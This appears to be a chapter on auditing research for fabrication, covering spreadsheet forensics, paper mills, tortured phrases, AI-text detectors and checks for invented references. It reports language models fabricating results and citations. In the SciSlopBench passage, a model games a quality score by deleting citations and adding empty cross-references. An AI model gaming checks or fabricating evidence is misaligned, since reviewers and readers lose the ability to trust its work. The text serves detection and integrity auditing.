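Bramley and colleagues searched 209 trials from the second period for a reliable way to identify the bad ones without patients' data, and found none. The journal had this data for all 35 of the worst trials. Each of the 35 came from a single hospital or centre, and they tended to have fewer authors, but the same was true of many sound trials. A standard assessment of trial design didn't identify the worst trials either.

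Journals can get such data if they ask before publication. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, requested it for 68 trials under review at *Anaesthesia* and received it for 59 (87%). GRIM's inventors had asked after publication, and 9 of their 21 requests succeeded. Bramley's request also led six trial teams to report their own errors and another to withdraw its paper before anyone had checked the data. Checking the data takes more work than obtaining it, and Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on a single spreadsheet.

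### Evidence inside the spreadsheet

A spreadsheet file can also contain traces of how somebody edited it. The best-known work of this kind comes from Data Colada, a blog run by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson. In 2021, Data Colada and a group of anonymous researchers examined an experiment on honesty from a 2012 paper. An insurance company had supposedly asked customers to report their cars' mileage, and the data covered 13,488 policies. The distances driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher, as if a random number generator had produced them. Real people drive moderate distances far more often than extreme ones. Many also round the mileage they report, but the newly reported readings showed no rounding.

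Half of the original mileages for the first car were in the typeface Calibri and half in Cambria, and the Cambria entries were near-copies of the Calibri ones with up to 1,000 miles added. The blog concluded that someone had doubled the dataset by copying it and adding random numbers. Dan Ariely had supplied the file to his co-authors, but nobody could tell from the data who had fabricated them. The evidence of copying was not visible in the paper, but the researchers could see it because a later team had posted the original spreadsheet.

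Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) used a more technical method on another experiment in the same paper. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, they noticed that the 101 rows were sorted by experimental group and then by participant number, except for a few out-of-place rows. Those rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

A modern Excel file is a compressed folder of smaller files. One of these, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If someone moves a row, calcChain may still list its formulas in their old position. Simonsohn and colleagues looked up the misplaced rows in calcChain. Row 70, for participant 7, was in one of the treatment groups, but calcChain placed it between rows 3 and 4, which belonged to participants 3 and 10 in the control group. Participant 7 would have been there if the rows were sorted by participant number. The researchers concluded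 that someone had moved the row by hand from one group to another.

Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata* warns that Excel can reorder the calcChain list when someone edits or recalculates a workbook, and that different series of edits can produce the same list. So calcChain can support one account of what happened, but it doesn't rule out every other. Simonsohn and colleagues admit they couldn't explain every oddity in the file, and that one of the six rows they traced had moved within its own group, which changed nothing. Francesca Gino, the co-author who ran the experiment, denies altering the data and has sued Data Colada. In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, she accuses the blog of choosing the rows that suited its case.

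An earlier copy of the data is better evidence than calcChain, because nobody has to infer what changed. Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*, describes a report by a forensic analyst whom Harvard, then Gino's employer, hired for its legal dispute with her. According to the report, Gino saved the research assistant's file, which had 98 participants, one evening in July 2010, and less than 22 hours later she emailed her co-authors results from a version with 101 participants and many changed values. The analyst also concluded that someone had falsely dated a file that Gino offered in her defence. The computer listed the file as last modified in 2010, but the date Excel had stored inside it was in 2023. Copying a saved file can make the computer's date later than Excel's, but not earlier. Gino says the file is genuine and the allegations are false.

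### The 2026 Ariely retraction

An earlier version also settled the main question about a 2002 study of deadlines by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, which had become a standard reference on procrastination. In one experiment, one class had to hand in three papers by evenly spaced deadlines, while students in another class chose their own deadlines. The study reported that students who chose spread-out deadlines did better than classmates who didn't.

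Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, tried to work out how the spreadsheet's final grades were calculated from the marks for papers, project and exam. In the class with fixed deadlines, a simple average that included full marks for participation matched every student's grade. In the other class, the same rule matched the grades of 36 of 49 students. The other 13 grades were off by exactly −20, −10, −6, +4 or +10. Twelve of these changes favoured the hypothesis, and the finding disappeared without the 13 changes.

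The class average was 85.76 both with and without the changes, so no check of the printed average could have detected them. But Wertenbroch had put a draft of the paper online in 2001, before the peer reviewers asked for the extra finding. The draft had the same class averages but a different test result, t(95) = 2.92 instead of the published t(97) = 3.03. The recalculated grades reproduce the draft's result, while the spreadsheet's grades reproduce the published one. So somebody must have altered the grades between the two versions.

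The signs were cruder in the paper's other experiment, in which people corrected errors in documents. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) found in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 participants with a single final deadline had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections in each of three documents. The twins' participant numbers were always ten apart. People who did well on one document did hardly any better than others on the next, whereas in a later replication, people's scores on different documents were closely related. Only 11.7% of the estimates of time spent were round numbers, compared with 85% in the replication.

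*Psychological Science* retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, the day the second post appeared. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* reports that the journal could not confirm that the data were authentic and complete, and that both authors agreed to the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) wrote that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence of tampering convincing and had asked for the retraction in July.

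The case ended quickly, but the evidence had existed for years. Ariely emailed the spreadsheets in 2006 to Kyle Hyndman, then a graduate student, who passed them to Data Colada in 2023. Hyndman and Alberto Bisin also published a replication, which failed to reproduce the original result. In *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, Retraction Watch quotes the journal's editor, Simine Vazire, as saying that the failed replication alone "wasn't a basis for considering retraction or investigation". The retraction depended on the spreadsheets, which were available because Hyndman had asked for them and kept them for 17 years.

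### Tables that a language model invented

People who fake data by hand copy rows, forget to round and leave entries in the wrong typeface. A language model that invents a results table may leave different traces. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector for such tables in papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 papers on real research topics with made-up results, and compared them with 1,012 recent papers written by people. Together the papers contained 5,284 tables.

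The detector splits each table into its words (titles, headings and row labels) and its digits. A second language model measures how predictable each part is. GPT-4o's headings looked much like human ones, but its digits were unusual by comparison. Its tables were also too tidy, with more repeated values, more columns that steadily rose or fell, and fewer decimal places. Results from real experiments are messier, with a new method doing better on one task and worse on another. These differences are hard to see by eye. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables did only moderately better than chance.

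The detector did very well on new papers from GPT-4o. Given one fabricated and one human paper at random, it rated the fabricated one as more suspicious 98.7% of the time. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human papers, it caught 93.3% of the fabricated ones. But all the fabricated papers in its training data came from GPT-4o, which was already old. When Huang and colleagues tested it on 197 papers by the newer GPT-5.2, it ranked the pairs correctly 88.3% of the time and caught only 21.8% of the fabricated papers at about the same false-alarm rate. If 2% of papers were fabricated, the share of flagged papers that were actually fabricated would fall from 26% to 8%.

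All the AI-written papers in the study were fabricated and all the genuine results came from humans, so the detector may have learned to recognise how a model writes tables, whether or not anyone ran the experiment. Better training data from newer models would not fix this. An auditor of AI output needs to tell an AI system that ran its experiments from one that made them up, and the study did not test that. Huang and colleagues recommend the detector only for deciding which papers to read by hand.

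### When a model invents the raw data

A forger can pass most of the checks on summary numbers by inventing the individual answers first and calculating everything else from them. Every average is then possible, every p-value matches its test, and groups assigned at random differ by about as much as chance predicts. Few human forgers did this, but an AI system that can run code can do it in seconds. GRIM and statcheck will still catch careless fabrication, including numbers that a model writes without calculating them, but passing these checks is almost no evidence that the study took place.

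Inventing raw data well is harder, because the forger has to get right every relationship that a checker might test. Language models can already do part of this. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three of them summary figures for 12 variables from hip-fracture patients and asked each for 1,000 patient records. One of the datasets differed from the requested figures by an average of only 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers wanted to help people who cannot access real records, but a forger could use the same method.

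Data can have realistic summary figures and still be physically impossible. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) examined model-made measurements of electrical resistance with plausible averages and spread. The measurements departed from Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, by only about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is more exact than any instrument allows. Real measurements would be off by about 10⁻³ ohms. But a forger who knows about this trace can remove it. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026), which showed that ordinary AI products can produce convincing measurements of quantum devices, points out that adding the noise of real laboratory instruments would make detection even harder.

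Its proposed defence is to ask for much more than the data behind the figures. A paper on quantum devices typically shows 5 to 10 of the hundreds or thousands of datasets the laboratory recorded. Faking those few is now easy, but faking the whole collection, including failed runs and calibrations that are consistent with each other, would take far more work. For research an AI system carried out on a computer, the equivalent collection is the code and the logs of every run, including runs the paper leaves out.

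## Screening for mass-produced papers

A dataset forged with enough care can pass every check on its images and numbers. A paper mill has to produce thousands of papers cheaply, so it reuses templates, pictures and contacts at journals. Each paper may look ordinary by itself, and the reuse shows only when somebody compares many of them.

### How a paper mill works

Paper mills mainly sell authorship of articles, often very poor ones, that their customers did not write. Yagmur Ozturk, who studies mills, described the trade in an interview with Berroir (2026), *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*. Mills also sell citations and help with visa applications. Ozturk and three colleagues searched for offers tied to conferences of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional body. They expected to find about a hundred and recorded nearly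 4,000.

In August the computer scientist Richard Fateman got an unsolicited email offering him paid co-authorship of articles bound for prestigious journals, according to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026).

Customers buy papers because employers and funders count publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write for them or writing for others. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (The BMJ, 2026) puts the number of suspected mill papers at more than 400,000 over 20 years, and the mills' income at tens of millions of dollars a year.

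A paper mill can submit its papers to journals like anyone else, or work through a broker who has some influence over a journal's decisions. Mills' agents have tried to bribe editors, and have taken over the whole editorial process at some journals.

Richardson and colleagues looked for signs of mass production by linking papers that PubPeer commenters had reported as sharing images. This gave a network of 2,213 papers and 4,188 links. The network fell into clusters, and in nearly all of them the papers came out around the same time and with only a few publishers. Papers by authors who had each stolen an image independently would be more spread out. The pattern fits a paper mill that draws on one stock of images and places its papers in batches.

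Unusual citation patterns can also be a sign of mass production. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 33,000 articles in cancer journals, in which the suspect papers had unusually many citations but few readers. Because a high citation count on one paper looks like success, screeners have to compare it with the citation counts and readership of other papers to see that it is suspicious.

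### Tortured phrases

The tortured phrases that Guillaume Cabanac's software looks for come from attempts to hide plagiarism. Plagiarism checkers compare a manuscript's strings of words with those in published texts. To get past them, a mill can copy a passage and run it through a "spinner", a program that replaces words with synonyms from a thesaurus. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law* traces the technique to people who built networks of fake web pages to fool search engines.

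A spinner treats each word separately, so it garbles technical terms. "Random forest", a standard machine learning method, becomes "arbitrary timberland", and "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor". In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) fed the correct terms into a free spinner called Spinbot and reproduced the phrases they had found in journals.

Cabanac and colleagues then looked closely at *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal with the most matches. One paper on nursing after heart valve surgery contained a reworded description of a water leak detector, along with the circuit diagram. The journal's median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, and blocks of ten or more papers shared almost the same dates of submission, revision and acceptance. They estimated that the journal had accepted about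 500 questionable articles. Nobody had commented on PubPeer about any of its recent papers.

Their list of 30 phrases grew into the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that now tracks more than 8,000. The tool searches about 130 million publications every week, according to Cabanac and Labbé's article *Problematic Paper Screener* in The Conversation. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the screener had flagged more than 18,000 articles with at least five different tortured phrases.

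A single match is weak evidence, since an honest author might write a phrase like "enormous information". IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, the screener's own results page, therefore lists only articles with five or more matches or at least one obvious phrase. These make up 3% of articles with any match.

With a strict enough rule, the method is very precise. CNRS News reports that when people checked articles containing two or more phrases like "flag to clamor", at least 98% turned out to be real plagiarism. More than 1,500 of the nearly 6 million articles published in 2021 met that rule, which implies perhaps 30 false alarms. Few tests could stay accurate at such a low base rate, but this one does because hardly any honest author would write such phrases by accident.

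The software can still make mistakes when finding the phrases. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, by Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, compared the screener with a program that searches article texts directly. Of the top 200 results, 48 were false positives caused by problems in indexing or searching the database. These results were not a random sample, so they don't give a general error rate, but they are a good reason to check the paper itself before accusing anyone.

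The screener also finds only phrases that are on its list. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) used language models to look for new ones. The best method had a recall of 87% and a precision of 61%, so experts still have to check the candidates.

Ophélie Fraisier-Vannier, who also works on problematic papers, told QS Insights Magazine that mills no longer have to copy a text and disguise it, because language models can generate a new one. Cabanac tried to make language models produce tortured phrases and could not. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* reports that the publisher Sage had to correct a retraction notice that blamed a language model for the tortured phrases in a paper. The paper dated from February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

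The screener also searches for marks left by careless chatbot users, such as a chatbot's statement that it has no access to real-time data. An author can delete such a statement in seconds, whereas a spun paper may contain dozens of broken terms.

### Editors who accept too many bad papers

A mill that changes its writing software may still use the same editors. Richardson and colleagues tested for this at PLOS ONE, a large journal that names the editor who accepted each paper. The test works like this:

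1. For each year, calculate the share of the journal's papers that it later retracted.
2. Give every paper an editor accepted the chance of retraction for its year.
3. Work out how likely each possible total of retractions is for that editor. This is like tossing a differently weighted coin for each paper, and statisticians call the result a Poisson binomial distribution.
4. Flag the editor if the real total is too high to be plausible as bad luck.

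PLOS ONE has retracted 702 of its 276,956 papers, or about 0.25%. At that rate, an editor who accepted 100 papers would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing three or more retracted. But the journal has had 18,329 editors, and if each had accepted 100 papers, about 40 would have had three or more retractions by chance. Three retractions are therefore not strong evidence against an editor, so Richardson and colleagues used a stricter threshold, chosen to keep false alarms to about 5% of the editors flagged.

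The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for papers with critical comments on PubPeer. Counting each editor once and adding those whose own submissions went unusually often to flagged colleagues brings the total to 45. These editors made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the journal's papers, but 30.2% of its retracted ones.

Part of that 30.2% follows from the method, which selects editors with many retractions. A journal that suspects one editor will also check the other papers that editor handled and find more to retract. The connections between the editors are better evidence of collusion. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted. One group, active between 2020 and 2023 at institutions in four countries, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers the group accepted, with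 nearly identical notices about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

By these figures, PLOS ONE has retracted about 6% of the papers that the 45 editors handled, roughly 30 times the rate for other editors. An auditor with limited time should start with those papers, but the editor's name alone is weak evidence against any one of them. The test also can't show that a company was involved. Richardson and colleagues note that some of the flagged editors may belong to an informal circle of researchers who do each other favours.

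A similar test could apply to people who approve large numbers of AI-written reports. It would need a record of who approved each report and which reports later proved wrong.

### A broker that changes journals

Richardson and colleagues also followed a business called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which lists journals where it can guarantee publication. They used archived copies of its website to track the list, which grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. In all, 188 different journals appeared on it at some point.

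Many universities give credit only for papers in journals that a major index covers, so a journal loses its value to a mill's customers when an index drops it. The index Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 ARDA journals it covered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. In May 2021 ARDA took a group of dropped journals off its list and then replaced them with new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping".

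These journals often published articles outside their stated subjects. One journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals that the team inspected fully, the share of off-topic articles ranged from 34% to 98.7%. A reader who found only the hazelnut article, through a search engine, might have seen nothing wrong with it.

### How fast the problem is growing

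Richardson and colleagues combined several expert-made lists into a set of 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers and compared its growth with that of the whole literature. The yearly growth rates in this table are calculated from their doubling times.

| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
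| All papers | 15 years | 5% |

At these rates, six years would multiply the number of suspected mill papers by 16 and the number of retracted papers by about 3.5.

The 1.5-year figure measures papers that somebody has caught. If people search more or get better tools, the number of suspected papers rises even when the number of fake ones stays the same. Richardson and colleagues say that changes in detection effort may have produced false trends, that large-scale fraud may always have existed without anyone noticing, and that experts think most mill papers are still undetected. So the figures are good evidence that known cases are outpacing retractions, but much weaker evidence of how fast mills are growing. Mills that switch to language models could distort the trend in the other direction, because they will stop producing tortured phrases and disappear from lists that depend on them.

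### What publishers run at submission

Publishers now try to stop papers from paper mills before peer review. They check email addresses, author identifiers, references, text, images and metadata, according to *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026) from STM, a trade association of scientific publishers. STM runs the STM Integrity Hub, a shared platform that lets publishers apply many screening tools to a manuscript. One supplier of these tools is Clear Skies, which makes a mill detector called the Papermill Alarm.

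A shared platform can reveal duplicate submissions that no single publisher sees. Paper mills sometimes send one manuscript to several journals at once, and each journal receives what looks like a normal submission. The Hub used to look for duplicates by comparing titles, abstracts and other metadata. *A community driven boost for research integrity*, a page from the publisher Elsevier, describes a newer tool that compares full texts.

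The Hub screened more than 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). That rose to 125,000 in September 2025 (STM, 2025) and 200,000 in June 2026 (STM, 2026). The Hub stopped about 1,000 suspected mill papers a month on both of the later dates, so the share it stopped fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. The newer members may receive fewer mill papers, or mills may have become better at avoiding the tools. The fall may also mean very little, because AIP Publishing, a member, says the 1,000 is based on publishers' estimates.

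Some publishers have reported that up to one in seven of their submissions probably come from mills. If one in seven submissions to the Hub came from mills, it would receive more than 28,000 mill papers a month and stop only about 1,000 of them. One in seven is a maximum and probably includes false alarms, so the real gap may be much smaller. STM's published totals can't be used to measure the gap because they include neither false alarms nor misses.

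The BMJ study is more open about its method. It trained BERT, a language model, on the text of 2,202 retracted mill papers and then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers. The model flagged 261,245 of them, nearly 10%, and was 91% accurate on papers that experts had assessed.

Accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so it can't show how many of the flags are correct. If the model wrongly flagged 4% of sound papers, about 100,000 of the flags would be false. At 9%, false alarms could account for nearly all the flags. QUT (2026), the Australian university that employs Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, stresses that the flags are not confirmed fraud and that specialists should check them. Three journals are testing the tool on new submissions. The tool was trained on papers that journals had already caught and retracted, so it may do worse on papers from mills that have changed how they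 write.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Some journals and conferences also screen for text that a language model wrote or edited. The detectors they use learn from examples of human and machine writing, so their accuracy depends on which models supplied the examples. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) measured how this screening is affected when people move to newer models.

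Researchers took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in *PNAS*, a leading American science journal. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to its key points and then rewrite it from those points. They trained detectors on the results and set each one to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

Detectors trained on the same model they had to catch found a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. But a new model's text reaches journals before anyone has trained a detector on it, so the researchers also trained detectors only on the same company's earlier models. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models with predecessors. They caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although the detector for the Meta model just before it had caught 99.2%.

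So detectors can work well through several model releases and then fail at the next one, rather than getting worse gradually. For the most part, the more two models differed in vocabulary, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other. Detectors trained on the three newest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by the older GPT-4, so retraining only on new models leaves older text undetected.

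Training on every model creates a different problem. Nakajima and Mizuno tried it in two ways:

| | Human abstracts wrongly flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 separate detectors, any of which can flag a text | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| One detector trained on all 23 models | 0.8% | 33.8% |

The 23 separate detectors wrongly flag different human authors, so together they falsely accuse about one in eight. The single detector avoids this but misses a third of the newest model's text. Resetting the 23 detectors' thresholds to match the single detector's false alarm rate helped, but they then missed one in six machine-written texts.

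The researchers also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use. It wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. It missed 45% of rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences, so authors' chances of getting caught depended partly on their field. The company replaced this version of Pangram at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

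NeurIPS, a major AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen its position paper track and rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. If the submissions resembled the *PNAS* abstracts, very few of those rejections would be mistakes. That is uncertain, because other detectors have wrongly flagged non-native English speakers more often, and the *PNAS* abstracts had been edited by a journal. The experiment also covered only full rewrites of abstracts, while many authors use a model just to correct their grammar.

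### Looking at reasoning instead of wording

A detector that ignores vocabulary might survive a change of model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, built a test called SciSlopBench around how the parts of a paper connect. It contains 390 papers that AI systems generated, mostly in computer science, each paired with a human paper on a similar problem. Six measures count the following faults:

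- sections, tables and figures that no other section refers to;
- sentences that repeat earlier sections;
- claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them;
- citations that the paper never compares with other work or relates to it;
- diagrams filled with details that don't help to explain the method;
- tables of results without a single concrete example.

The combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, and the first measure alone did so in 90.5%. Binoculars, the best wording-based detector the team tested, identified it in 68.7%.

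Choosing between two papers is easier than judging one, because the checker knows that exactly one of them is AI-generated. When Oh and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of human papers, the combined score caught only 27% of the AI papers, slightly more than the 24% that Binoculars caught. If one submission in ten were AI-generated, about 38% of the papers flagged by the combined score would be AI-generated. The first measure alone caught 65%, so the team's way of combining the six measures probably loses some of the evidence.

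The human papers had all been accepted at leading venues, while the AI papers had not passed any comparable selection, so the score may partly separate good papers from average ones. When Oh and colleagues applied it to submissions to ICLR, another AI conference, it separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. Language models could not write a paper in 2017, so the score must partly measure weaknesses that human-written papers also have.

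That makes the score more useful to an editor, who can ask for a repair, but less useful for working out who wrote the paper. AI systems can also remove the signs it measures. When the team told a model which faults the score had found, the model lowered the score without improving the reasoning. In one paper it deleted a repeated sentence and four citations, and in another it added pointless cross-references throughout the conclusion. A second method kept an edit only if the experiment's records and code supported it. This improved the papers and brought them much closer to the human ones, but it would also make them harder to detect.

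### Why machine-written does not mean wrong

Every rewritten abstract in Nakajima and Mizuno's experiment described a real, published study. A perfect detector would have flagged all of the rewrites without finding any fabricated results. It would also have passed an invented study that a person had written up.

The early work on tortured phrases showed the same problem. Cabanac and colleagues ran a detector made for GPT-2, an early language model, on 389 abstracts that *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had accepted within 30 days. It scored 81% of them above 90%, compared with 3% of a large sample from the same publisher. But 36% of a set of ordinary Chinese abstracts that Google Translate had put into English also scored above 90%, and a garbled passage about football-playing robots, from one of the suspect papers, scored only 1.5%. The researchers warned that text with a high score might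 be scientifically sound, and read the papers themselves before criticising them.

Whether a machine wrote a text matters when a conference has banned such writing or an author has lied about it. Detecting machine-written text can also help a journal find paper mills, if mills use language models more than honest authors do. It becomes less helpful for this as honest authors start using the same tools.

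An AI detector gives almost no new information to a customer who knows that AI helped write a report. Deloitte disclosed its use of generative AI in the Western Australian universities study, but readers still had to look up the references to learn which ones were false.

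## Checking whether cited sources exist

References are the easiest part of an AI output to audit, because a cited work either exists or does not. A checker can look up most academic works in free indexes such as Semantic Scholar, which covers more than 200 million papers. This requires no raw data or cooperation from the author, and little knowledge of the subject. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

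A failed lookup doesn't prove that somebody invented the work. Authors mistype titles, translate them from other languages and cite works that no index covers. They also copy references from one another, so one author's mistake can spread through many reference lists. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, mentions a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. Tay argues that references to nonexistent works were already common before ChatGPT.

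### Counting invented references without accusing anyone

This is why Zhao and colleagues estimated a total instead of judging each reference. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four places: arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science preprint server SSRN, and a 10% random sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, a biomedical archive. Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe the procedure:

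1. Extract the title from each reference, and drop references that have none (18.2% of the total).
2. Search for the title in a combined index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another free database. Small differences in spelling or a missing subtitle don't matter. This step matched 95.1% of references.
3. Clean up the rest. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references to news articles, software and other non-academic sources, and extracted titles again where the first attempt had gone wrong. After a second search, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.
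4. Look for those in Google Scholar. A reference passes if Google Scholar lists the paper itself, or if at least three other records cite the title. One record is not enough, because Google Scholar creates entries from reference lists, and the only trace of an invented work may come from the paper under test.
5. Compare the share that is still unmatched with the share in November 2022, just before language models came into wide use, and attribute the increase to them. The comparison adjusts for changes in which journals and other venues authors cite.

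Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 1.5% of references had no match before language models and 1.9% have none now. Among a million new references, 19,000 are unmatched. Ordinary errors would account for 15,000 of these, so about 4,000 are probably invented. In general, for *R* references, an old unmatched share *u*₀ and a new one *u*:

invented references ≈ *R*(*u* − *u*₀)

Only 4,000 of the 19,000 unmatched references are invented, so someone who assumed that every unmatched reference was invented would be wrong about 79% of them.

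The method assumes that ordinary errors are as common as they used to be. If authors started citing more works missing from the indexes, the calculation would count those as invented. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having students search for 100 unmatched references from each collection without language models. The share that did not exist roughly matched the estimates, which is good evidence that the method works.

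| Collection | References | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Rise in papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10%) | Rise in papers with at least half unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 1.5 points | 0.2 points |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central (sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

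Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections contain 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. Their data end in August, so they extended a growth curve to cover the rest of the year, and the total is much less exact than it looks.

The last two columns show that these references are spread thinly across the other three collections, as they are on arXiv. Moderation and peer review remove few of them, and a journal's standing is a poor guide to their rate. In PubMed Central, excluding the top and bottom tenth of journals, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear link to how often a journal's papers are cited.

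The authors' experience is a better guide to which papers to check. On arXiv, last-named authors on affected papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. But a famous name in a reference is no reassurance that the source exists. Real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than researchers named in real references.

An audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz found far fewer cases. Tay reports that it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and that one in 458 papers from 2025, or 0.2%, had at least one. The rise that Zhao and colleagues measured in PubMed Central is more than six times as large, probably because Topaz's team checked references that came with a PubMed identifier, the number the index assigns to each paper. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so this check catches it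 only when the reference carries another paper's identifier. Zhao and colleagues' method is better for estimating the size of the problem, though Topaz's is better for naming particular papers.

### Tools that judge single references

Correcting a document requires knowing which of its references are false. Many programs now check this, and several are free. They split a reference into title, authors, journal and year, search one or more indexes, and compare the closest result with the reference as written.

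Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested one such tool, which runs on the website AtomGPT. It rates the match in each field from 0 to 100 and combines the ratings:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The tool rates a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or more, "partial" if it scores 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" if it scores lower. The team tested it on 100 false references that GPTZero, a detection company, had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed by hand. The tool rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. Its recall is 94% if a "partial" rating counts as a flag and 66% if it doesn't.

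The formula explains many of the partial ratings. A reference with a real title gets 60 points for the title alone, so it cannot count as "likely hallucinated", even if every author is invented. In the partial group, titles scored 93.6 on average and author lists scored 8.1. A user who looks only at the lowest category will miss references that pair a real title with invented authors.

Because all 100 references were false, the test could not measure how often the tool flags real references as false. The tool might do so when Semantic Scholar limits a user's requests, because Semantic Scholar then sometimes returns nothing and the tool gives the reference a score of zero.

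In a small test of his own, Tay ran 100 references through a checker called Scholar Sidekick. The references came from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve papers before citing them. The checker marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some lacked a DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication), and others had appeared under different titles in different versions. The sample contained no invented references, so any flag was bound to be a false alarm.

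A stricter program catches more but leaves more work for people. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked papers from four supercomputing conferences with a program that accepted only exact matches. It typically left 5 to 10 references per paper to look up by hand, which would be roughly 1,800 to 3,500 references for the 353 papers from 2025. Of these, 38 were untraceable or had substantially reworded titles, so only one or two flags in 100 led to a real problem. A reviewer can manage the lookups for one paper, but doing them for a whole conference is a lot of work.

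The 38 bad references were in 13 papers. The same four conferences had no bad references in 2021. In 2025, all four required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no author disclosed using it for citations.

Web links need a different check, because no index lists every page that has ever existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a tool that first tries to open the link. If the page is missing, the tool looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An old copy means the page used to exist. If there isn't one, the tool treats the address as probably invented.

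In outputs from ten models and research agents with web search, dating from 2024 and 2025, 3% to 13% of the links had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but they could be too high, because a real page that nobody archived would also count as invented. When three models could use the link checker while answering questions, confirmed dead links fell to less than 1% of the links they gave. For another 10% to 20%, the checker could not tell whether the link was dead, often because a site blocked automated visits or charged for access.

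### When the index contains the fake

All these tools rely on indexes that invented works can enter. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Bienz and colleagues traced one suspicious title to ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. The paper had empty figures and was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

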